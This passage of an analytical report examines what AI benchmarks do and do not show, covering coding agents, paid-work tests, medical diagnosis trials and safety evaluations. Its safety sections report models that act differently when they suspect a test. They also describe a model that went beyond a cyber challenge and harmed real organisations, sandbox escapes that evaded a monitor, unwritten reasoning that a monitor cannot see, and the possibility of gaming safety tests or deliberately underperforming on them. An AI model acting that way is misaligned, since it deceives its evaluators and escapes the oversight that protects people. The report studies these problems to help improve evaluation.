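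The same study could therefore support a headline that AI has nearly tripled developers' output or one that it has had no visible effect on how much new software people use, and each would be accurate for the measure it used. A manager who wants to know whether developers write code faster can look at commits, but one who has promised customers more features needs to look at releases. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports 16.46 million public commits credited to an AI tool in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, but notes that commit counts do not show how much usable software resulted.

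The estimates have limits. Nobody assigned the tools at random, and developers may adopt one just as they start a busy period. Developers who adopted Docker, which has no AI, also made 23% more commits in the long run. The release estimates are based on the minority of developers who had published a release shortly before adopting a tool, and those estimates were close to zero for two of the three products that the researchers reported separately. The developers adopted their agents in 2025, so the study provides little evidence about agents released since then. It also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, which is what most business teams would want a coding tool for.

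### What a coding score supports when choosing a tool

Suppose the refund retailer's software team wants a coding agent. The team has reason to drop a candidate that scores very low on SWE-bench Verified or SWE-Bench Pro, if the test was set up properly. A lead of a few points near the top of either benchmark doesn't justify buying an agent, because faulty tasks, memorized fixes or retrieved answers could each explain the lead.

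The team also has to check which agent software produced the score. CAIS ran three OpenAI models on SWE-Bench Pro with Terminus-2, a simple program that gives a model only a command line, and with OpenAI's own Codex.

| Model | With Terminus-2 | With Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The largest model led the smallest by 13 points with Terminus-2 and by less than three with Codex. A team that planned to use Codex could have paid for the largest model because of its lead with Terminus-2, even though most of that lead disappeared with Codex. OpenAI has since replaced these models, but a team still needs scores for the combination of model and software it would use.

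Current tests of whether a maintainer would accept a patch are a better starting point. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index that has averaged results from a version of FrontierCode, a set of command-line tasks and a set of questions about existing code since October 2026. A team that mainly wants patches it can merge should look at the FrontierCode result on its own. Even that result is not the share of patches a maintainer would accept, because a patch with a blocking fault scores 0 and any other scores between 70% and 100%. An average of 50% could therefore mean that anywhere from 50% to 71% of patches had no blocking fault. The team should also compare only scores from the same version of the index, which the firm has revised seven times since launching it in May. This is easier if each score comes with a record of how the firm produced it.

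For the final choice, the team can give the remaining tools some of its own recent issues and measure how long its developers need to make each patch ready to merge. For example, 100 issues might take 80 minutes each to fix by hand. Tool A passes the tests on 80 of them, and each passing patch needs 30 minutes of review and repair. Tool B passes on only 70, but each passing patch needs ten minutes. If developers fix the failed issues by hand, they spend 80 × 30 + 20 × 80 = 4,000 minutes in total with tool A and 70 × 10 + 30 × 80 = 3,100 with tool B. Tool B therefore saves the team 15 more hours than tool A, despite its lower test score.

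## Paid work and medicine: test scores compared with results in use

Software teams can choose from many coding benchmarks, but buyers in most other occupations first have to find out whether any benchmark covers the work. Several researchers have checked this coverage by comparing benchmarks with records of what people do in their jobs and what they ask AI to do.

### Which kinds of work benchmarks cover

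Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, started from a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations. The study included ratings of how much time ChatGPT could save on particular job tasks. Miller and Tang sorted the tasks with the largest savings into six capabilities, then checked these categories against data from more than four million prompts to Anthropic's Claude. The 100 most common tasks made up just over half of the prompts, and each fitted at least one capability. Miller and Tang then looked for widely used benchmarks of each capability.

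| Capability | Share of use in the 100 most common tasks | Widely used benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Several, including SWE-bench |
| Reviewing work | 58.9% | None |
| Generating text and ideas | 25.5% | Two, both for writing |
| Finding information | 16.6% | Several, including MMLU |
| Summarizing | 16.6% | Two |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | None |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a task can need several capabilities. Reviewing work, which includes commenting on the tone of an email, was the second most common use but had no benchmark. The size of this gap depends on how the researchers drew their categories, since they counted correcting errors in existing software, which SWE-bench tests, as both technical assistance and reviewing work. The prompts also came from one company's users, many of them probably programmers, whereas a survey that Miller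 and Tang cite found that 88% of employees who use AI have non-technical jobs.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed mapping of agent benchmarks to occupations. It collected 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and used GPT-5 to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities they involve. Two people checked 90 of the matches, and agreement was about 90%.

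Most of the benchmark tasks were in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Some other fields where people also work mostly on computers had very few tasks.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The tasks also concentrated on getting information and working with computers. Few involved dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues think benchmark builders favour work that is easy to specify and check. Convenience also shapes how teams choose metrics.

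Coverage figures like these need careful reading, because one matching task is enough to count an activity as covered. The 43 agent benchmarks covered 35 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities (85.4%). *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) mapped a different collection of 452 benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found none for 17 of them, all physical or managerial, which leaves 24 covered.

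A match in the map can mean little. The entry for "assisting and caring for others" lists 21 benchmarks, but nine are versions of MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions don't involve caring for anyone, and another is a machine-translation test. Two are versions of HealthBench, which does concern health. A hospital could use the map to find candidate benchmarks, but its staff would have to read the tasks before relying on the count.

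Another approach is to write new tasks based on jobs. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, derived more than 6,000 text tasks from O\*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They found that AI was improving steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. Their sample is broad, but it includes only text tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt.

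### Two tests of economically useful work

OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, both compare AI output with work by paid professionals. People often cite them as evidence of how much work AI can do, but their scores have differed widely.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, and other experts reviewed each one several times. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices.

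For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers, along with the clients' briefs and files, and added some work from other sources. For one project, a person spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects, ten of them public |
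| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides and emails | 3D models, video, audio, designs and web applications |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| What the AI receives | A request, often with reference files | A brief and the client's files |
| Who grades | Professionals from the same occupation, who aren't told which work is the AI's | Trained evaluators, with three judging each project and the majority deciding |
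| What counts as a pass | The grader prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | The AI's work meets the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it |

According to Brand and Burnham's *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Epoch AI, 2026), GPT-5.2 passed 71% of GDPval tasks at its highest reasoning setting. The same model completed 2.5% of the projects on the Index. GPT-5.2 Pro had the top GDPval score in February 2026, at 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

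The pass standards explain little of this difference, because neither is clearly stricter. On GDPval, usable work fails if the professional's is better. When OpenAI had experts look again at tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. On the Index, slightly weaker work can pass if it meets the brief and a client would accept it. But GDPval doesn't separately require that a client would accept the work, so a poor report could pass if the professional's was worse.

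The kind of output matters much more. A language model can write a report directly, but to make an animation it has to operate specialist software, watch the result and notice what looks wrong. In the Index's first round of tests, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of AI submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and data visualization.

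Brand and Burnham also point to the longer projects. GDPval's results support this explanation, since models won less often on tasks that took people longer. Later results from the Index do not support it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents were no less successful on projects that would take a person longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they could not do some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music.

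A weak setup also lowered the models' scores on the Index, but it was only part of the reason they were low. According to Brand and Burnham, the first tests had a one-hour limit and lacked much of the relevant software. The organisers later fixed these problems, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

### How scores on the Index rose

The best score has since risen quickly.

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed |
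|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also gives scores of about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports the July score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project in 240. With 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a margin of error of about six points, so Fable 5.2's lead is much too large to be due to chance.

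These scores depend on the agents' tools and budgets as well as on the models. By July, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a graphics processor when it needed one. A second agent criticized its work until the work was good enough or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. These changes bring the test closer to how a company would use a strong agent, but they also mean that part of the rise since 2025 may come from better tools and larger budgets.

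The Index also covers only some kinds of freelance work, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of all freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues began with 64 categories from the freelance site Upwork and excluded those that a fixed test could not easily assess. The final projects cover 23 categories. Tutoring and project management are missing because they require contact with a client or a team. An agent that completed every project on the Index might still do badly at these jobs.

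The score also counts a small job as much as a large one. In 2025, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects accounted for only 1.2% of the money ($1,720 of $143,991). A company that wants to know how much of its freelance budget AI could replace needs the percentage of money, not of projects.

### Who grades the work

Human grading is slow, which tempts evaluators to automate it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. The center set the judge's threshold so that its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human graders' rate, then tried the judge on two newer models.

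| Model | Pass rate from people | Pass rate from the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models almost as people did, but it gave the newest ones success rates two to three times as high. In Koyejo's terms, it worked as a compass but failed as a certificate. One reason for the inflated scores is that a grader has to operate the same software that agents struggle with. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. An automated judge that never opens the 3D file will miss the defect.

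The human grades may also be less reliable than they look. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed, but almost every project failed in that round. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time, so the high figure is weak evidence that the evaluators could recognize good work. This matters more now that the best agent passes two projects in five. On GDPval, where passes and failures were more evenly mixed, human graders agreed 71% of the time.

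### From a pass rate to time saved

A manager usually wants to know how much time or money a model would save, and GDPval's makers calculated this for a simple case. An expert asks the model for a piece of work, checks it, and does the whole job again by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R is the time needed to check its work, w is its win rate and H is the time a person needs to do the job alone.

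For the public tasks, experts averaged 404 minutes to do the work themselves (H) and 109 minutes to review the model's output (R). GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. If an expert tries GPT-5 first, reviews the result, and redoes the work when it isn't good enough, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced its files 90 times as fast as a person, but using it this way made the expert only 1.12 times as fast.

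By the same formula, the model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) / H, about 28% here. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so using it would have slowed the work. A model that won 60% of the time and took as long to run and check as GPT-5 would make the expert about 1.5 times as fast. To save much more time than that, people would have to spend less time checking.

These are estimates, because nobody timed experts using the models in their jobs. They may be too low because an expert can often repair a weak draft without starting again. They may also be too high because they don't count the damage from serious mistakes that an expert fails to notice. When experts rated the severity of GPT-5's losses, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers.

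GDPval's requests are also unusually complete. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, and GPT-5 did worse. An employee who delegates work to a model has to write those details down or accept weaker results, and the formula doesn't include the time spent writing them.

A test by Epoch AI suggests how much these omissions may matter. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead its index of general capability, met the standard it expects of an employee. A law firm or a shop has other standards and might get a different result. Still, Fable 5.2 had just set the record on the Remote Labor Index, and Epoch AI could not tell from that record whether the model could do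 its work.

### Medical knowledge and help for patients

In medicine, researchers have measured how much people benefit from a model's ability when they use it. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues ran a randomized experiment, published in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written scenarios describing someone with symptoms. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and what the person should do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had decided the correct answers beforehand.

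The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth, a control group, could use any source they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
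| People using a model | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |
| Control group | At least as often as people using a model | About as often as people using a model |

A developer who tested only the models would have reported that they recognized the conditions almost perfectly, but people who used those models did no better than people who didn't. The contrast is smaller for choosing an action, because the models alone were right only a little more than half the time.

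The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, well below 94.9%. Participants often left out important symptoms, as patients do when they don't know which details matter. Many participants also did not include a relevant condition in their answer even when the model had mentioned it. The models usually suggested several possibilities, and participants had to work out which ones to take seriously.

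Medical exam questions don't test how well people describe their own symptoms or whether they believe the model's reply. The question writer has already chosen the relevant symptoms and set them out clearly, and a program scores the model's answer directly. Bean, Payne and colleagues found that models' scores on these questions did not predict how well people did with the models' help.

The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people and varied less, so this test also failed to reveal the problem. A language model tends to describe symptoms clearly and understand the reply.

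The participants in the experiment were not ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it better or worse than someone reading about it. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions before they answer, so the percentages may be out of date. A developer who believes that a new model has closed the gap would need another test with people to show it.

### What MAI-DxO's diagnoses can support

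Microsoft has tested MAI-DxO, a medical system meant to reach a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests, as a doctor would. This is more realistic than answering an exam question because the system has to choose what information to gather.

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced the first version of the test, in which MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The 21 doctors in the comparison averaged 19.9%. The Stack's article *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that these doctors were all generalists and could not use textbooks or search engines, or consult colleagues.

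Microsoft published a further study in *Science* in October 2026 and described it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. This time the physicians had reference materials, and the cases included more typical ones from emergency care.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 (no references for physicians) | 85% | 20% |
| Very hard journal cases, 2026 (references allowed) | 83% | 36% |
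| More typical emergency cases, 2026 | 80% | 47% |

MAI-DxO's lead was 65 points in the first comparison, 47 in the second and 33 on the emergency cases, so its size depends heavily on which cases the researchers use and how the doctors are allowed to work. The lead was still large in every comparison, and the 2026 study removed one of the strongest objections to the first.

The design supports the claim that MAI-DxO correctly diagnoses simulated cases of these kinds more often than generalists working under the same conditions. It does not show that MAI-DxO would diagnose patients more accurately than a hospital, where generalists can refer very hard cases to a specialist.

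It also gives little evidence of how MAI-DxO would handle people who have nothing seriously wrong with them. Suppose 10,000 people see a doctor about a headache and ten have a dangerous condition. A system that detects nine of the ten would score well on a test made up only of dangerous cases. But if it also wrongly flags 5% of the others, it would send about 500 people for tests they don't need. Measuring how often this happens in practice requires a test that includes serious and minor cases in the proportions doctors usually see.

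Other claims need trials, and each needs a different one.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Doctors diagnose better with MAI-DxO | A trial that randomly assigns doctors to work with or without it |
| People can use it safely without a doctor | A trial with members of the public, followed by one with patients |
| Patients are healthier as a result | A trial that follows patients and records recovery, missed diagnoses and harm from unnecessary tests |
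| It lowers the cost of care | A comparison of actual spending, including follow-up care |

Microsoft has some evidence on cost, since MAI-DxO also spent less than the doctors in the 2025 test. But TechRepublic's *Microsoft's Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* notes that the cost estimates used US hospital prices and left out follow-up care.

The experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues is most relevant to the second claim. MAI-DxO generates its own questions, which might help people who don't know which symptoms to mention. But in a simulated case, the answers come from a written medical record, whereas a patient at home may misunderstand the question, forget when the pain began or ignore the advice.

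## Safety: when a test score is read as evidence of low risk

Safety decisions usually depend on the absolute level of risk, so the safest of five models may still be too dangerous to release. Similarly, MAI-DxO could diagnose more simulated cases than a group of doctors and still harm patients too often for a hospital to use it.

The most serious harms are rare, so a test can easily miss them. Suppose a developer examines 10,000 conversations and finds no serious failure. The true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. If customers hold 100 million conversations a day, up to 30,000 of them could go badly wrong. Even that calculation assumes the test conversations were like the real ones.

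A mistake may harm people who don't use the system. If a developer underestimates how much its model would help someone build a weapon, most of the victims will have no connection with the developer.

### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

A developer can raise some "safety" scores just by training a larger model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on common safety benchmarks correlate with general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as progress in safety.

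They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores. Each model's value on it became its capabilities score:

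capabilities score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

Here B is the table of rescaled scores, with one row per model, and PC₁ is the list of weights.

Finally, they used the Spearman correlation to compare the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% if the two orders are identical, about zero if they are unrelated, and negative if more capable models do worse on safety. With five models, swapping the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth gives a correlation of 80%.

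| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two US college entrance exams | 81.5% |
| MT-Bench and the capabilities score | 78.7% |
| Two tests of general ability, on average | 67.5% |
| Chatbot Arena and the capabilities score | 62.1% |

Researchers used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena (now called LM Arena) to measure alignment, in the sense of how well a model's answers match what people want. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations that a language model grades. Scores on both benchmarks correlated with the computing power used in training about as strongly as with capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could improve its scores on such tests without making its models any safer.

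The exact figures are uncertain. The models ranged from half a billion parameters to more than 100 times that, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. With only 26 models, the true figure for Chatbot Arena could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%, and the researchers call anything below 40% low.

A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability can still suit some safety objectives. If a model recommends wrong drug doses because it is bad at arithmetic, a more capable model is safer for patients, and scores on a good dosing test should rise with capability. The correlation matters when a developer uses the score to claim that it has improved safety in some way other than by making the model more capable. A low correlation proves little, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since a meaningless test would also have one.

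Ren and colleagues asked developers of safety benchmarks to report this correlation. In 2026, Desai and colleagues still found the problem in accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ.

A newer worry is that developers may train models to do well on the safety tests themselves. Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests. The method in *Safetywashing* could miss this. If only some developers train for a benchmark, its scores will depend partly on who did so, which lowers their correlation with capability and makes the benchmark look like a purer measure of safety.

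### Knowledge tests and laboratory work

Governments and developers want to know whether a model would help an untrained person cause harm with biology or chemistry. Question sets are an easy but indirect way to test this. On these tests, models' knowledge of the two subjects appears to be well beyond PhD level, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary of the institute's findings by the trade association techUK.

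Laboratory work takes more than knowledge. A person has to handle materials, notice when a step has gone wrong and work out why. A question set, much like a medical exam, tests only whether the test-taker can answer clearly described problems.

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI helps novices with the practical work. It randomly assigned 153 people to attempt a series of laboratory tasks either with access to language models or with only the internet. It published the results in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

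| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the main sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. Anyone predicting the outcome from the question sets would probably have expected a much larger advantage.

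But the trial doesn't rule out that AI helps. Only about nine people completed the main sequence, so the result is compatible with anything from AI reducing the completion rate by about four-fifths to nearly tripling it. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Someone deciding whether to release a model should give more weight to the top of that range than to the lack of a significant difference.

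Another 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested only work done on a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. Language models can therefore help a lot with written problems even when their help in the laboratory is small or hard to detect.

The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and a similar trial of the strongest current models might have a different result. In Anthropic's more recent exercise, which involved no laboratory work, teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to write reports on two scenarios, and graders assessed the reports. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

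The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A reader who looked at only one of these measures could conclude either that risk is increasing rapidly or that the plans are still poor. Mowshowitz agrees that the model doesn't cross Anthropic's next threshold for biological risk, but wants to know what score would have crossed it. He also doubts that the exercise would give advance warning of a model that did cross it.

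Anthropic does not treat the difficulty of laboratory work as a reason to relax its safeguards. In a reply included in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has strict biological safeguards partly because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials". He adds that the company has blocked possible attempts at misuse.

A model that can't answer basic biology questions is unlikely to guide a novice through practical work, so a low score on a question set is some evidence of low risk. Current models score too high for that argument to apply, but their scores don't establish that the risk is high. Evaluators therefore need studies of people doing the practical work. Researchers have also proposed reporting standards to make the limits of each test clear.

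### Models that suspect a test

A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying and would behave the same way outside the test. In tests by AISI, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can consider whether it is being tested without letting that affect what it does. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to check for such an effect. It found signs in 43% of the audit transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the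 model's behaviour changed, or even whether it became better or worse.

A test's external validity depends on that missing estimate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of runs, the evaluator will observe a rate of

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 5% ≈ 0.3%.

If the model is rarely suspicious in real use, its rate there will be close to 5%, about 17 times the test result.

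The evaluator could instead count only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion. A test of 1,000 runs would include about 40 of these. If none of the 40 contained a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%, compared with 0.3% after 1,000 ordinary runs without a failure. The 40 might also be unusual in some other way, such as having simpler tasks.

Evaluators can't be sure that they have found every suspicious run, because a model can reason without writing its thoughts down. AISI measured this ability with mathematics problems. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, concludes that many of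 the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the challenge and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

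*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies had similar but less prominent problems.

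Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. This is sensible because a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation could do real damage. But good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of safety, since it may have behaved well only because it expected someone to check.

Evidence from real use avoids some of these problems. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in March, it worried that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested had weakened the alignment assessment. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and a few weeks without a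 major incident can't rule out a rare disaster.

### The dispute over Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on its models as of mid-July. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the previous rating was very low.

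Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, not with a single score. Three of its main arguments could fail for different reasons.

| Argument | Anthropic's claim | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| The models lack the ability | They are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | They hide what they can do, or a new model improves suddenly |
| The models would not try | Severe misalignment that affects most situations and remains undetected is very unlikely | They recognise tests and behave well in them |
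| Safeguards would limit the harm | Catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from misalignment limited to certain contexts, is likely to be mitigated | Monitors miss what the models do |

Anthropic acknowledges several of these weaknesses. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognize tests more often and have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

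The disagreement affects what Anthropic can conclude about its next model. If a model is safe because it reliably does what its developers intend, a more capable version trained the same way may be safe too. But if it is safe because it can't cause a catastrophe, each increase in ability weakens the argument that it is safe. METR's agreement was about the July models, so it doesn't automatically apply to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is still low.

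Anthropic gives four reasons for claiming that undetected, widespread misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training these models received, and the alignment assessment. Each reason alone supports a weaker claim, which Anthropic words as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately strong reasons can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. For example, if earlier models also hid misalignment during tests, experience with those models and the alignment assessment would both be weaker evidence than they seem.

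The third argument depends on how well monitors work. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would think.

AISI's later experiments also show some limits of monitoring. Researchers had models try to escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

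The model escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, but it refused to try in 64% of all runs. Counting every run, it escaped undetected in about 16% (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% is the better measure of how well the monitor works against a model that is trying to escape, because the 16% also depends on the model's willingness to follow this particular instruction. Neither figure measures how likely the model is to try to escape during ordinary work. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

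METR describes its review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the evidence in it supported its conclusion, but could not search Anthropic's other records for evidence against that conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

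METR had much more access for a second review in November, which covered the risk that AI could speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. As ai.rud.is notes, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area were saturated. A developer can use a low score to argue that a model is below a threshold, but a score near the maximum can't show how far the model's ability exceeds the test's hardest tasks.

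Cotra, who works at METR, thinks reviewers can't yet properly verify companies' safety claims because most are too general to prove or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. In this dispute, the evidence might include how Mythos 5 behaved in matched situations with and without signs of a test, and which kinds of misconduct the monitors missed.

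### What the EU's code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets standards for this kind of evidence. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires evaluations of models with systemic risk to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible.

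| Requirement | Meaning | A question for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the conditions tested and does not come from a flaw in the method | Were there enough runs, and did the model see the answers in training? |
| External validity | The result is a suitable proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test | Does the model behave the same way when it does not suspect a test? |
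| Reproducibility | Others can get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions | Can an outside group repeat the test with the same prompts and settings? |

The biology trial had good internal validity because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. Its external validity for current misuse risk is more doubtful, because it used older models and a determined person might work longer than the participants did.

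The Code also requires signatories to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately underperforming. This addresses test awareness more directly than a larger sample would, but nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm that a capable model has not recognised a test. Even a developer that describes every difference between its test and real use may not know which ones the model detected.

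If a developer publishes its test prompts so that others can repeat the test, later models may learn from the prompts and recognise similar tests more easily. The developer can instead share the prompts privately with regulators or independent evaluators, who can then repeat the test.

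## Records that show which claims a benchmark cannot support

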